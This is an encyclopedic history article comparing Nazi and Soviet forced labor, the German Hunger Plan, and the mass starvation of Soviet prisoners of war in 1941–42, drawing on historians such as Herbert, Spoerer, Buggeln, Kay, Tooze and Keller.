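# Exploitation and extermination in Nazi and Soviet forced labor

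## The German and Soviet forced labor systems

Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union ran two of the largest systems of forced labor in modern history. Forced labor here means work that people do under threat for an authority they cannot leave. The Soviet system kept the shape it took in 1929 until Stalin died in 1953. The German system grew from 1938 and ended with Germany's defeat in 1945. Both held a wide range of people, some of whom lived not much worse than free workers while others starved within weeks of arriving. Both states killed a great many of the people whose labor they wanted.

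### Germany: four groups of captives

The German leadership went to war without a plan for foreign labor. According to Herbert, in *Forced Laborers in the Third Reich*, the country already lacked some 1.2 million workers and could find them only among German women or abroad. Nazi leaders disliked both options but chose foreigners as the lesser evil, trusting the police to contain any dangers they posed. By May 1940 more than a million Poles were working in the Reich, and slightly more than a million French prisoners of war followed that summer. In the spring of 1941 the regime froze the total at just under three million because it expected a short war and the return of its own soldiers.

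Germany's failure to take Moscow that winter ended this expectation. In March 1942 Hitler made Fritz Sauckel, a regional party boss, his plenipotentiary for labor. In about two and a half years, the army and the labor offices deported 2.5 million Soviet civilians to Germany, roughly 20,000 a week. By the summer of 1944, 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in the Reich, more than a quarter of its workforce.

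Foreign civilians were the largest group in that count, at 5.7 million. Some had come willingly, especially from allied countries and in the early years. Elsewhere the occupiers closed local firms, cut the food stamps of families whose members failed to register, called up whole age groups and eventually seized people in raids on cinemas and churches. Western Europeans received about the same wages and rations as Germans, at least on paper. Poles and Soviet civilians had to wear badges, paid special taxes and got much less to eat. More than half of these eastern workers were women, and Herbert describes the typical forced laborer of 1943 as an eighteen-year-old schoolgirl from Kiev.

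Prisoners of war made up a little under two million of the 1944 total. The Geneva Convention protected French and British prisoners fairly well but did nothing for Soviet prisoners. Most of the Soviet soldiers captured in 1941 died before Germany made any serious use of their labor.

Jews formed a third group. The German authorities put unemployed German Jews to work in segregated gangs from late 1938. In October 1939 they began imposing forced labor on all Jewish males aged fourteen to sixty in the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany did not annex. Each ghetto's Jewish council, a body of Jewish officials answerable to the Germans, had to supply the workers. The regime had decided to remove these people and, from 1941, to murder them, whether they worked or not, so a job could at best delay this.

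The fourth group, the concentration camp prisoners, mattered little to the war economy until 1942. Before then, the SS, the Nazi organization under Heinrich Himmler that ran the camps, had used work there mostly as punishment. The number of prisoners then rose from 110,000 in September 1942 to 203,000 in April 1943, about 524,000 in August 1944 and more than 700,000 in early 1945. Spoerer (2010) reports in *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* that of some 1.65 million people who entered the concentration camps between 1933 and 1945, only about 100,000 left through ordinary release before the war ended.

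Herbert's cautious estimate of the total number of these workers in the Reich over the whole war is 12 to 12.5 million. The economic historian Spoerer (2002), in *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*, roughly estimates 13.5 million, of whom 80 to 90 percent were forced. About 2.5 million of them died in German custody, most of them camp prisoners or Soviet prisoners of war. *Forced laborers*, an overview by the German history project Departure Neuaubing, breaks the total into 8.5 million civilians, 4.6 million prisoners of war and 1.7 million camp inmates. These add up to more than 13.5 million, presumably because many people moved from one status to another. The army, for example, turned most of its Polish prisoners into civilian workers.

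Estimates of the number of unfree workers outside the Reich are much less certain. Buggeln, in *Unfreie Arbeit im Nationalsozialismus*, a German essay on classifying unfree work, cites one estimate of 36 million in the occupied countries and another of 7 million. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of unfree work. In the occupied Soviet territories, the Germans declared a duty to work for every inhabitant aged eighteen to forty-five, and a historian could count all of these people as unfree workers or hardly any of them.

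### The agencies that competed for them

Several German offices shared control of this labor. The labor offices, under Sauckel from 1942, assigned foreign civilians to employers. The army held the prisoners of war and hired them out in battalions through the labor offices. Only the WVHA, the SS economic and administrative head office under Oswald Pohl, supplied concentration camp prisoners. It took over the camps in March 1942. Another SS office, the Reich Security Main Office, commanded the secret police and decided who went into the camps. It opposed employing most foreign groups on racial and security grounds, even where this hurt production. The armaments ministry under Albert Speer, by contrast, wanted output and would improve conditions if the extra production covered the cost.

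Spoerer describes how a firm obtained camp prisoners. The firm applied to the regional armaments command, which judged how urgent the work was. The camp commandant then inspected the site and the housing, and Pohl approved or refused the request. If he approved, the firm's representatives went to the camp and chose prisoners by their training and health. The firm paid a daily fee per prisoner. Most of that money went to the Reich treasury, so the SS earned little, but it gained power because it controlled the country's last reserve of labor. Speer thought this power worth fighting over, and from October 1944 his ministry took over the final decision on firms' applications.

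Many firms competed for camp prisoners, and their reasons went beyond wages. Peter Hayes argues in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (2004) that companies such as the chemical concern IG Farben, by taking forced laborers when no other workers were available, proved to the regime that they were doing their utmost and deserved to keep their monopolies.

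### The Soviet Union: camps, colonies and special settlements

The Soviet state had kept labor camps since the civil war, but they stayed fairly small until Stalin's drive to industrialize. In June 1929 the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, ordered that convicts serving three years or more go to camps under the OGPU, the political police. The prisoners were to settle the far north and east and extract timber and minerals there. The police soon set up a main administration of camps, whose Russian abbreviation, Gulag, became the name of the whole system.

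Soviet forced labor involved three kinds of confinement. *Camps* held people with longer sentences, often in remote places, where they did the heaviest work: logging, mining, digging canals and laying railways. *Colonies* held people with shorter sentences, usually nearer home, who worked in farming or light manufacture. *Special settlements* held deported families, who lived in villages or barracks under a police commandant and could not leave the district. The first large wave of special settlers came in 1930 and 1931, when the state drove about 1.8 million peasants from their land as "kulaks", supposedly rich farmers who stood in the way of collective agriculture. During the Second World War, the police deported entire nationalities in the same way, including the Volga Germans, the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars.

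Historians gained access to the Soviet police's prisoner counts around 1990. The camps held roughly 180,000 people at the start of 1930 and 500,000 at the start of 1934. Camps and colonies together held about 1.9 million at the start of 1938, during Stalin's Great Terror, and again at the start of 1941. The total fell to about 1.2 million by early 1944, as prisoners died or went to the army, then peaked at around 2.5 million in the early 1950s. When Stalin died, there were also some 2.7 million special settlers. A common estimate is that 18 million people passed through the camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953.

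That last figure is far larger than the number held at any one time because most Soviet prisoners had fixed sentences, and in most years the camps released hundreds of thousands of them. A Soviet prisoner could reasonably hope to outlive his sentence, while prisoners in Buchenwald were held indefinitely.

The other large difference was who was in charge. The Soviet police ministry (the OGPU until 1934, then the NKVD, from 1946 the MVD) both guarded the prisoners and was their main employer. Its prisoners dug the canal from the White Sea to the Baltic and mined coal at Vorkuta, nickel at Norilsk and gold on the Kolyma. Like any industrial ministry, it answered to the government for output targets. It also lent prisoners to other ministries, but conflicts between guarding prisoners and meeting production targets, which in Germany set one agency against another, mostly took place inside a single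 organization.

### Ranking the captives: exit, voice and survival

Legal labels such as "civilian" or "prisoner of war" are a poor guide to how people lived. A French prisoner of war, for example, was much safer than a Soviet one. Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker therefore sorted foreign workers in Germany by their actual situation, using two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. A worker has *exit* if he can end the job at short notice, and *voice* if he can complain about conditions with some prospect of being heard. They added a third test, whether the worker's chance of surviving was close to that of a native worker of the same age and sex. They used these tests to define four ranks, shown here with the survival rates that Buggeln reproduces from their work.

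| Rank | Exit | Voice | Main groups | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | yes | yes | Croats, Slovaks, Italians until September 1943 | 99% |
| Forced laborers | no | yes | French, Belgian and Dutch civilians; French and British prisoners of war | 98% |
| Slave laborers | no | no | Polish and Soviet civilians; Italian soldiers interned after Italy changed sides | 89% |
| Less-than-slaves | no | no | Concentration camp prisoners, Jews in forced labor, Soviet prisoners of war | 41% |

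The name of the bottom rank comes from Benjamin Ferencz, an American lawyer who fought for compensation. Spoerer defends it by arguing that an ordinary slaveholder has an economic interest in keeping his slaves alive. The SS leadership stressed the value of prisoners after 1942, but the guards often went on driving them to exhaustion and death, so calling these people slaves "is almost euphemistic".

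Buggeln accepts most of the ranking but not this last step. Slavery on the Caribbean islands also killed at extreme rates, yet nobody concludes that the people on those plantations were not slaves. He would call the bottom rank slave labor with a high mortality rate. His earlier article, *Were Concentration Camp Prisoners Slaves?* (Buggeln 2008), traced the disagreement to the choice of model. Historians who deny that camp prisoners were slaves have mostly compared them with slaves in the American South. The point seems right, and it matters for more than vocabulary, because if slaveholders sometimes worked people to death for profit, a high death rate cannot by itself prove that whoever controlled the laborers had stopped caring about profit.

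A group's rank could also change over time. Soviet prisoners of war died in enormous numbers until 1942, but Buggeln thinks that by 1944 their death rate was probably no higher than that of the Italian internees, whom the table puts one rank higher. Soviet camps would be even harder to rank because their death rates varied widely from year to year. Eurozine's *From private to state slavery and back again* argues that prisoners of both the German camps and the Gulag could count as slaves under nearly every definition except the legal one. Buggeln finds the idea of cheap mass labor with no value of its own in both systems.

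### A simple account of when captives live

What "no value" means can be made more exact. The scheme that follows is this reference's own device and not one that historians of either system use. Take a holder of captives who cares only about output. Three quantities matter to him:

- *V*, the value of a captive's work in a month;
- *C*, the monthly cost of food, housing and guarding;
- *R*, the cost of replacing him, which includes capture, transport, training and the work lost in between.

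If *V* is greater than *C*, the captive is worth keeping. How well the holder feeds him depends on *R*, the cost of replacing him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a properly fed prisoner produces 100 a month and costs 60, a surplus of 40. On starvation rations he produces 80 and costs only 30, a surplus of 50, but he dies after five months and the holder must replace him. Spreading the replacement cost over those five months reduces the surplus to 50 − *R*/5 a month. If a replacement costs 100, the surplus is 30, and the holder does better to feed the prisoner properly. If a replacement costs 25, the surplus is 45, and the holder gains more by working him to death. The two policies yield the same surplus when *R* is 50.

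That calculation does not involve hatred. It fits Buggeln's Caribbean case if planters there could buy new slaves cheaply enough. Because training raises *R*, it also fits Spoerer's rule of thumb for the German camps, that the more skill a job required, the better the prisoner's chance of survival.

The fourth quantity, *G*, is what the rulers believe they gain from the captive's death, for reasons of race, security or revenge. It excludes saved food, which *C* already includes; in a famine, *C* rises. A positive *G* offsets the loss from having to replace the captive. If *R* is 100 and *G* is 60, the holder loses only 40 from a death, which is below the break-even point, so he starves a man he would otherwise have fed. If *G* exceeds *R* and a substitute is available, he kills even a productive worker. *G* is negative when rulers regard a death as a loss or an embarrassment.

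*G* matters most when a captive's work is worth less than his upkeep. A holder who cares only about output will then stop supporting the captive, but has no reason to kill him rather than release him, since both save the same food. Whether the captive dies or is released depends on *G* and on what the rulers fear he might do once free.

Agencies may hold captives for reasons other than output. Hayes cites a German construction firm whose managers calculated in 1941 that prisoners of war piling stone cost them more than free German workers would have. The four quantities may also fall on different parties. A German firm got the work of camp prisoners and paid a fee, while the SS usually fed the prisoners and replaced those who died, so an unskilled laborer's death cost the firm almost nothing. In the Soviet system, more of the four quantities fell on the police ministry itself, although it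 too could expect the courts to send it more people.

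## The German plan to feed the army by starving Soviet civilians

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its officials planned to feed the army and the Reich from Soviet farms, and they expected tens of millions of people to die as a result. Neither Nazi nor Soviet rulers ever came closer to judging people purely by the food they consumed. Historians call this the Hunger Plan. According to *The Purpose of the Russian Campaign Is the Decimation of the Slavic Population* (Kay, 2013), officials at the time called it the Backe plan, after Herbert Backe, the second-ranking man in the food ministry.

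### Why Germany wanted Soviet grain

The British blockade had cut continental Europe off from overseas grain. Because of this, writes Tooze (2026) in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, a reprinted passage from his history of the Nazi economy, the German leadership believed by December 1940 that this was the last year in which it could be at all confident about food. The countries Germany had conquered in the west also grew less grain than they used. Without new supplies of feed, farmers would have to slaughter their animals, as German farmers had done in 1916. Nazi leaders blamed the defeat of 1918 largely on hunger at home and did not intend to let Germans go hungry again.

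Ukraine, which looked like the obvious source, exported little grain beyond the Soviet Union because people in Soviet cities ate most of its surplus. Those cities had grown enormously since 1928, when Stalin began to industrialize the country. Most economists in Berlin concluded that conquering Ukraine would bring Germany little food for years, but Backe concluded that Germany should stop the grain from reaching the cities.

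The army had its own reason to want Soviet food. It planned to send in three million men and 600,000 horses, and its supply staff could not see how the few routes eastward could supply them all. If the troops and horses ate local grain, the trains and trucks could carry fuel and ammunition.

### How the plan was to work

Backe's reasoning appears most fully in a set of economic guidelines dated 23 May 1941. They came from the agricultural group of the Economic Staff East, part of the organization that Hermann Göring, the head of the German war economy, had set up to exploit the conquered land. American prosecutors presented the guidelines at Nuremberg in December 1945, and PHDN, a French history website, reproduces the transcript of that session.

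The planners estimated that Soviet citizens used 250 kilograms of grain a person each year. They calculated that cutting this to 220 and giving horses less feed would free almost as much grain as Russia had exported in peacetime. For a population of 170 million, a cut of 30 kilograms a person comes to about five million tonnes a year.

A cut of 12 percent spread evenly over the whole country would have caused hardship but would probably have killed far fewer people than the planners expected to die. It would also have required rationing everywhere, which the planners refused because, they wrote, it would give the population a claim on the German administration. Instead, they planned to close off the black-earth region of the south and the Caucasus, which had a food surplus, from the forest zone of the north, which included Moscow and Leningrad and had a shortage. The surplus would then stay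 in the south for German use. They noted that this could not work in Poland or France, because producers and consumers lived side by side and would trade secretly.

The planners intended to close industry in the north. They made an exception for the Caucasian oil district, which needed food from outside but supplied oil, cotton and manganese, and they hoped to keep the heavy industry of the Donets basin because it lay inside the surplus zone. German troops were to seize northern livestock quickly, before the inhabitants could eat it. The planners expected "many tens of millions" of people in the north to become redundant and either die or have to move to Siberia, and noted that no trains would be available to take them there.

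Backe put the "surplus population" of the Soviet Union at 20 to 30 million, though the guidelines contain no exact death toll. Himmler used Backe's figure in an address to senior SS officers a week before the invasion, and Göring repeated it to the Italian foreign minister in November.

The planners placed almost no value on the labor of northern Soviet workers. They judged the factories of Belgium and France much more useful to the German war effort than those of Moscow and Leningrad, and concluded that the grain should go west. Germany was still counting on a short war and did not expect to need the workers themselves. The war lasted longer than the planners assumed, and a year later Germany was deporting Soviet civilians to work in its factories.

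In the scheme set out earlier, the value of these people's work, *V*, was close to zero, while the blockade raised the cost of their food, *C*. A purely economic holder has no reason to prefer such people's deaths to their release, but only if the holder is feeding them, and Germany was not. They bought Ukrainian grain through their own economy and would have kept doing so if left alone, so letting them go saved no food unless they went somewhere else to eat. The calculation about grain therefore favored their deaths even without hostility, though hostility also mattered. The guidelines describe the Russians as a permanent enemy of Germany and Europe and favor Ukrainians, Belarusians and the Baltic peoples at their expense.

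### The dispute over the meeting of 2 May 1941

Three weeks before the guidelines, Backe and other senior officials met General Georg Thomas, the chief economist of the armed forces high command. Everything known about their discussion comes from a one-page memorandum. According to it, Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all German armed forces in the war's third year. If Germany took what it needed from the country, *zig Millionen* of people would undoubtedly starve. The German phrase means an unspecified number of tens of millions, although English versions often have "many millions". The memorandum ends by giving oilseeds and oilcake priority over grain. Harvard Law School's catalogue record, *Memorandum About the result of to-day's discussion with the State Secretaries*, lists the document's initials, "v.G.", as unidentified.

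Kay has argued that the memorandum records a broad agreement on mass murder. The publisher's summary of his book *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder* (Kay 2006) describes "a conscious policy of starvation". In an article of the same year, he ranked the meeting in importance with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials discussed the murder of Europe's Jews. He relied on the wording of the memorandum and the absence of any recorded objection. He also used attendance lists from later sessions of Göring's economic staff to suggest that many state secretaries, the top officials of the ministries, attended. He concluded that because those present accepted that the army would live off the land, they also accepted that civilians would starve.

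The German historians Arnold and Lübbers (2007) dispute almost every part of this in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*. They argue that the page records a demand by Backe, not a decision by the group. Thomas had called the meeting to settle questions of staffing and organization, and they think Backe used it to reveal what Hitler had privately approved. A draft directive from Hitler on how to exploit the conquered land was up for discussion, but Hitler never signed it, and neither he nor Göring issued such an order before the invasion. They add that Hitler, as dictator, did not need his subordinates to agree.

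Arnold and Lübbers also shorten Kay's list of participants. Kay thought that Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east, and General Alfred Jodl of the high command had probably attended. But Rosenberg and Jodl had arranged to meet each other that morning, and according to Rosenberg's diary, he did not see Thomas until 3 May. The army high command, which led the ground forces, sent nobody. Arnold and Lübbers think it proven only that Thomas and his staff, Backe and one other senior official attended, though they accept that two more men probably came.

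On the army's role, they point to what Thomas wrote before and after the meeting. In March he had asked whether Germany meant to exploit the Soviet economy or cannibalize it. In a memorandum of 5 May he asked for more grain, vegetable oil, mineral oil and coal, all of which required working farms and industrial plants. Gibbons (1977) gives some support to the view that Thomas was overruled. When Thomas raised doubts about the economic gains from an invasion, Göring dismissed them and announced that a new occupation policy, quite unlike the one in Poland, would solve the problem.

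In his 2008 reply, *Revisiting the Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941*, Kay maintained his main claim. Five years later he still described Backe's idea as state policy backed by the military leadership, the ministries and the political elite. Tooze also reads the page as an agreement among all the major agencies of the state. In his account, Thomas was a pragmatist who supported Backe because the scheme solved the army's transport problem.

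Arnold and Lübbers seem right that the page has too little detail to show who agreed to what, and Kay's list of attendees was partly wrong. They are less convincing on the army. The guidelines of 23 May came from a body that worked under military direction, and investigators found them among the files of the armed forces high command. In them the planners demanded that the east feed two-thirds of the armed forces "at any price", as the trial transcript on PHDN shows. Thomas objected to wrecking the Soviet economy, but the four concerns that Arnold and Lübbers list from his memorandum of 5 May are supplies for the troops, farm output, industrial output and transport, not feeding Soviet civilians. He valued Soviet production more than Backe did, but that would have protected only the people whose work he wanted.

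Historians still dispute whether "plan" is the right word. One German historian prefers "hunger calculus", arguing that the planners treated starvation as an unavoidable effect of taking the food. Lübbers (2010), in *Wehrmacht und Wirtschaftsplanung für das Unternehmen „Barbarossa“*, a dissertation on German economic planning for the invasion, keeps "Hunger Plan" because Backe's side had stated its aims before the attack. But he treats it as planning for the period after a victory that Germany expected within months.

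### What the occupiers did

That victory never came, and the German army never took Moscow or Leningrad, the two largest cities it was supposed to cut off. But the front line still separated Soviet-held territory from the Ukrainian harvest, which caused severe hunger behind the Soviet lines.

Leningrad suffered most. In the autumn of 1941 German and Finnish forces trapped about 2.5 million civilians and soldiers in the city. Tooze describes a paper in which the staff of the German 18th Army compared three ways of dealing with the inhabitants. The army could starve them all, which would kill many Communists and spare Germany from feeding the population, but the foreign press would exploit it and the sight might upset German soldiers. It could let them out to the west, where Germany would have to find food for them and many would die anyway. Or it could arrange for them to cross to the Soviet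 side, which might look generous but could turn into a public disaster on the way. The staff did not choose an option, and none involved feeding the city from German stores. Around the turn of the year nearly 4,000 people died each day, and about 653,000 died in the first eleven months of the siege.

The cities that Germany did occupy were harder to starve. Sealing off Minsk, Kyiv or Kharkiv from the countryside would have taken more troops than the army could spare. But police on the roads into Kyiv confiscated food from people trying to bring it in, and around Kharkiv, which was close to the front, German units took what they needed from the countryside. Hunger killed tens of thousands of people in these two cities, though estimates vary widely. Both were in or near the supposed surplus zone, but the army had first claim on the grain.

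But most city dwellers bought food on the black market or moved in with relatives in the villages. The planners had expected the distance between the southern fields and the northern cities to prevent this trade, but no such distance separated fields from cities in the areas the Germans occupied. Local officials also saw no point in provoking the population while the fighting continued, so they began handing out some food, though they avoided calling it a ration. One army administrator admitted that he and his colleagues had never really considered "that the Russians are still here too".

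The army failed to feed itself. In Belarus, where its largest force was concentrated, troops stripped the countryside of grain and cattle but still needed large food shipments from Germany. The scheme mostly failed to deliver the transport savings there that had made it attractive to the generals.

As the war continued, the occupiers also needed local people to work. Dieckmann and Quinkert (2015), in *Kriegführung und Hunger 1939-1945*, a German volume on warfare and hunger, describe the result as a selective hunger policy, under which the Germans fed groups they favored or needed and gave others little or nothing. In September 1941 German leaders set an order of priority for food, with combat troops first, then other soldiers, German civilians, and finally the population of the occupied territories. The Nuremberg prosecutors, in the transcript on PHDN, argued that this left almost nothing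 for anyone who did not produce for the German war effort. Within three months of the invasion, work therefore gave people some claim to food again, but it did not extend to dependents such as elderly parents. The title of Nicholas Terry's chapter on eastern Belarus in 1943 and 1944, in Dieckmann and Quinkert's volume, quotes a German warning against burdening the army with "unneeded mouths".

The people who could not leave or trade fared worst. German authorities barred Jews in the occupied cities from the food markets and from buying from farmers. In Minsk the official allowance for Jews was at most 420 calories a day. Captured Soviet soldiers, who were held behind wire and depended entirely on the army for food, died in far greater numbers. Tooze concludes that these were the only large groups the Germans could kill simply by not feeding them. The civilians of Kyiv and Kharkiv had no influence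 over the occupiers, but many could still leave, and this saved more of them than any German need for their labor did.

### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll differ mainly in whom they include. Dieckmann and Quinkert attribute more than a million civilian deaths to German hunger policy, mostly in the big Soviet cities, and count some three million dead prisoners of war separately. Timothy Snyder, in *Bloodlands* (2010), gives 4.2 million Soviet citizens starved by the German occupiers between 1941 and 1944. His figure includes prisoners of war and the dead of Leningrad, so it is close to Dieckmann and Quinkert's two counts combined. The totals still do not match exactly, because the three million prisoners include many whom the Germans shot rather than starved.

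The Russian Academy of Sciences published a similar figure in the 1990s, about 4.1 million, but it covers only civilians in the occupied territories who died of hunger or disease, not prisoners of war. It is several times higher than the German historians' estimate for civilians, in part because it includes deaths from epidemics and general wartime misery that those historians would not necessarily attribute to a policy of starvation. Even the highest of these figures is a small fraction of the 20 to 30 million deaths that Backe and Himmler expected.

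## Mass death of Soviet prisoners of war and the late turn to their labor

By the end of 1941 the German army had captured about 3.4 million Soviet soldiers, and by early 1942 about two million of them were dead. Most died of hunger, cold and disease, and German soldiers and police shot many others. The dead were mostly men of working age, and they died while German industry was short of workers. Hitler agreed to use Soviet prisoners' labor on a large scale only at the end of October 1941, when many had already died and many more were too weak to work.

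### From capture to the camps

The army took most of these prisoners in a few huge encirclements. In September and October, it captured well over a million men at Kyiv, Vyazma and Bryansk. In *Die Wehrmacht im Zweiten Weltkrieg*, a German essay on the army's war, Hürter points out that its commanders aimed for such encirclements and could foresee how many prisoners they would take, yet made hardly any arrangements to house and feed them.

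Most captives had to walk to the rear, often for hundreds of kilometers, and guards shot those who fell behind. When prisoners traveled by train, the armed forces high command allowed only open freight cars. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs*, army reports put deaths on the transports from the Baltic countries to Germany at 25 to 70 percent. Many camps were just fenced fields where prisoners dug holes for shelter. In August the army set a ration of 2,200 calories a day for prisoners who worked, too little to live on for long, and many prisoners received 700 at most. Some of their bread was made from sugar-beet husks and straw flour.

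According to the museum, almost 5,000 prisoners died each day in October. Two million had died by early February, an average of nearly 9,000 a day since the start of the invasion, so if the October figure is right, the worst months came later.

A shortage of German food does not fully explain why these prisoners starved. In February 1942 Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, complained in a letter to Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, that camp commanders had forbidden local civilians to give the prisoners food and had preferred to let them starve. The Nuremberg judgment, which PHDN reproduces, quotes the letter. Rosenberg had his own reasons to blame the army, because his ministry had to govern the civilians who saw the prisoners starving. But if he was right, the commanders were refusing food that would not have come from their own stores. They may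 have wanted it for German troops, or feared contact between prisoners and villagers.

The army also released some prisoners. In August 1941 the high command ordered it to free ethnic Germans, Balts, Ukrainians and men from the Caucasus, largely because the occupiers wanted the harvest brought in. By January 1942 the army had freed about 280,000 men, most of them Ukrainians. It did not consider releasing ethnic Russians, and it later freed fewer prisoners because of epidemics and because freed men might join the partisans. Releasing prisoners saved as much food as letting them die, and the army released men whose nationality it trusted, but it kept most of the Russians imprisoned and did not feed them enough to survive.

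### The first prisoners sent to Germany

The army brought roughly 500,000 Soviet prisoners to the Reich in 1941. Rolf Keller, a historian of the prisoner-of-war camps in northern Germany, has studied them in a chapter for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's symposium volume and in a 2011 book. These prisoners are a good test of how much the German leadership valued labor, because the army had no reason to bring them to Germany except to use their labor.

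Germany's labor ministry expected at least 800,000 unfilled jobs at the end of 1941, even if the Soviet Union collapsed and German soldiers came home. In the spring the army therefore planned to bring in more than a million Soviet prisoners. Hitler had forbidden their use inside Germany, except for the army's own needs, because he did not want "Bolshevist agitators" living there. The ministry asked Göring to help it get around the ban, and by mid-August about 200,000 prisoners had arrived. Hitler then stopped the trains and allowed only 120,000 prisoners to work in the Reich.

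According to Keller's summary of his book, which Ingolf Seidel posted on the German education site Lernen aus der Geschichte, the army had planned special camps for up to 50,000 men each, with solid barracks, delousing stations and hospitals. It set up twelve, but Hitler's limit, a shortage of materials and the army's own failings left them unfinished, and many prisoners lived in holes and earth huts into the winter. For the first few weeks there were no special rules on food, so Soviet prisoners were in principle entitled to the same rations as other prisoners of war. In early August the authorities set separate rations for them, which were far too low. That month a German living near the camp at Belsen noted in his diary that ten Russians had to share one loaf of bread and a little jam.

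This affected their work immediately. In the Diepholz district, more than 3,000 Soviet prisoners were reclaiming marshland. The head of the district, who asked for more food for them, wrote in September that the men had arrived so starved that he doubted they could carry a shovel. One died of exhaustion on the second day, and others ate grass. The foremen and guards beat them to make them work harder, but they still produced only 10 to 20 percent as much as the French prisoners who had done the job before.

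### The employers' arithmetic

Employers paid the army the same daily fee for a Soviet prisoner as for a French one. If a French prisoner moved ten cubic meters of earth in a day, a Soviet prisoner working at a tenth to a fifth of that output moved one or two, so each cubic meter cost the employer five to ten times as much. Keller concludes that Soviet prisoners' labor did not pay for itself.

The Hermann Göring steelworks at Salzgitter refused to pay the full fee, arguing that two French prisoners could load a twenty-ton wagon in one shift but ten Soviet prisoners could not. The steelworks wanted a discount and may have exaggerated, but its claim agrees with the figures from Diepholz. The commandant of the camp that supplied the men replied that the Russian was a good worker and recommended giving the prisoners their full rations. The steelworks paid after months of argument.

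The earlier calculation about working captives to death assumed that a starving prisoner still produced 80 a month, compared with 100 for a well-fed one. A starving Soviet prisoner produced only 10 to 20. If his upkeep costs 30, the holder loses 10 to 20 a month on him even when replacements are free. A holder who cared only about output would have fed these men properly or left them where they were. The German authorities instead brought them hundreds of kilometers by train to work, but fed them too little to do it.

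### The order of October 1941

By late September Germany had not won the quick victory it had expected. Arms factories needed more workers and were losing their own to the army. The army arranged to bring another half million prisoners to the Reich. On 31 October Hitler gave way and ordered the large-scale use of Soviet prisoners in the war economy. Announcing the decision, Keitel wrote that the labor shortage was becoming a dangerous obstacle for war industry and that prisoners had to eat adequately to work efficiently.

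But the government was unwilling to take the food from Germans. According to Keller, the food ministry calculated that, without cutting civilian rations, it could feed at most 300,000 of the roughly 700,000 Soviet prisoners it now expected in the Reich. The authorities raised the rations of those who worked to the level of other prisoners of war, but with only half the meat and fat. Prisoners who could not work got no meat or fat.

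The army made the same division in the east, where it held far more people. On 21 October its quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, cut the ration for prisoners who did not work to 1,487 calories a day, and the camps rarely provided even that. The army then held about 2.3 million prisoners, of whom a million were working. At a meeting on 13 November, Wagner said that Soviet prisoners "unfit for labor in the camps have to die of starvation", according to the notes of a chief of staff who was there, quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The German phrase is closer to "non-working prisoners", which would also cover healthy men for whom the army had no job.

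The rule also killed men who had been fit when it took effect. A prisoner who fell ill and stopped working had his ration cut, and on the smaller ration he could rarely recover enough to work again. Heavy labor on too little food sped up this decline. *Weapons and Warfare* adds that guards often mistreated fit and unfit prisoners equally, so that being fit for work made little difference to a prisoner's chances of survival. Unless healthy new captives kept arriving, the number of workers was bound to shrink.

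A regime interested only in output would not have adopted this rule, at least for men who could recover. With the same invented numbers, a month of full food and rest costs 60, and a recovered prisoner who yields a surplus of 40 a month covers that cost in six weeks. Germany was short of 1.4 million workers that autumn and had good reason to expect the shortage to last longer than six weeks. The food ministry's limit forced a choice about whom to feed first, but the limit itself came from the decision to protect German civilian rations completely.

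### The collapse of the winter

Under the new policy, the number of Soviet prisoners at work in Germany at first doubled, from 112,400 on 1 October to 225,000 in mid-November. But another 165,000 in the camps were unfit for any work, as were many of those whom the army sent out. On 14 November the army stopped the transports again because typhus had broken out. It closed the camps, and no new work detachments left them. By February 1942 only 150,000 men were working.

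Keller traced what happened to some of the detachments. On 22 October, 600 prisoners reached Bremen for construction work. They were too weak to start, so after a few days the city picked out the 350 strongest, but they achieved little. By 8 December, 300 of the 600 were dead, and the administration decided to send the survivors back to their camp. Its files describe the use of Russian labor as "a complete disaster".

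The Volkswagen plant at Fallersleben did better at first. It received 120 men on 3 November, gave them extra rations for a few days before putting them to work, and went on feeding them from the factory canteen. The results were satisfactory. The next 280 men arrived four weeks later in terrible condition, and four died just after their comrades carried them to their quarters. By 3 February 1942 the camps had sent the plant 835 prisoners, of whom only 30 were still working in the factory. Another 37 had died at the plant, which had also returned 230 sick or exhausted men to the camp at Bergen-Belsen, where most of them died.

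As at Volkswagen, the death rates of many work detachments look lower than they were. Keller writes that fewer men died in most detachments than in the main camps because some employers found extra food and many sent sick and exhausted prisoners back to the army. A firm that sent back a man who could not work stopped paying for him, and if he died, he died in the camp and not in the detachment. Losses were not lower in every detachment. At a gunpowder factory in Liebenau, 600 of 1,200 men died.

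Historians give different weight to disease. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum names epidemics as the main cause of death among Soviet prisoners by the end of 1941. In the Reich, according to Keller, typhus caused less than 10 percent of the deaths, and camp doctors mostly recorded "general weakness" as the cause. The army had foreseen a typhus epidemic but failed to prepare for it.

The Germans killed some prisoners because of who they were, regardless of how well they could work. Gestapo teams, with the army's help, searched the camps in Germany for Jews, political officers and supposed Bolshevik activists. By the middle of 1942 the SS had murdered about 38,000 of these men in concentration camps. In terms of the earlier scheme, the regime believed it gained more from their deaths than from their work, even during the worst of the labor shortage.

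Keller first estimated that 220,000 to 250,000 of the half million prisoners in the Reich died, and later raised the figure to at least 265,000, slightly more than half. If about two million of the 3.4 million prisoners died overall, then about 1.75 million of the 2.9 million who never reached Germany died, or 60 percent. The share is nearer two-thirds without the prisoners whom the army released. Selection for work in Germany therefore improved a man's chances somewhat, but he was still about as likely to die within months as to survive.

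### Soviet civilians in place of the prisoners

On 24 December 1941 Hitler declared the labor of Soviet prisoners decisive for the war economy and demanded every effort to keep them alive. By then the army had few healthy men to send. Rosenberg wrote two months later that only a few hundred thousand of 3.6 million prisoners could still work properly. Werner Mansfeld, the labor ministry official whom Göring had put in charge of distributing the prisoners, noted on 20 February that Germany would not have had its current labor problem if it had decided in time to use them.

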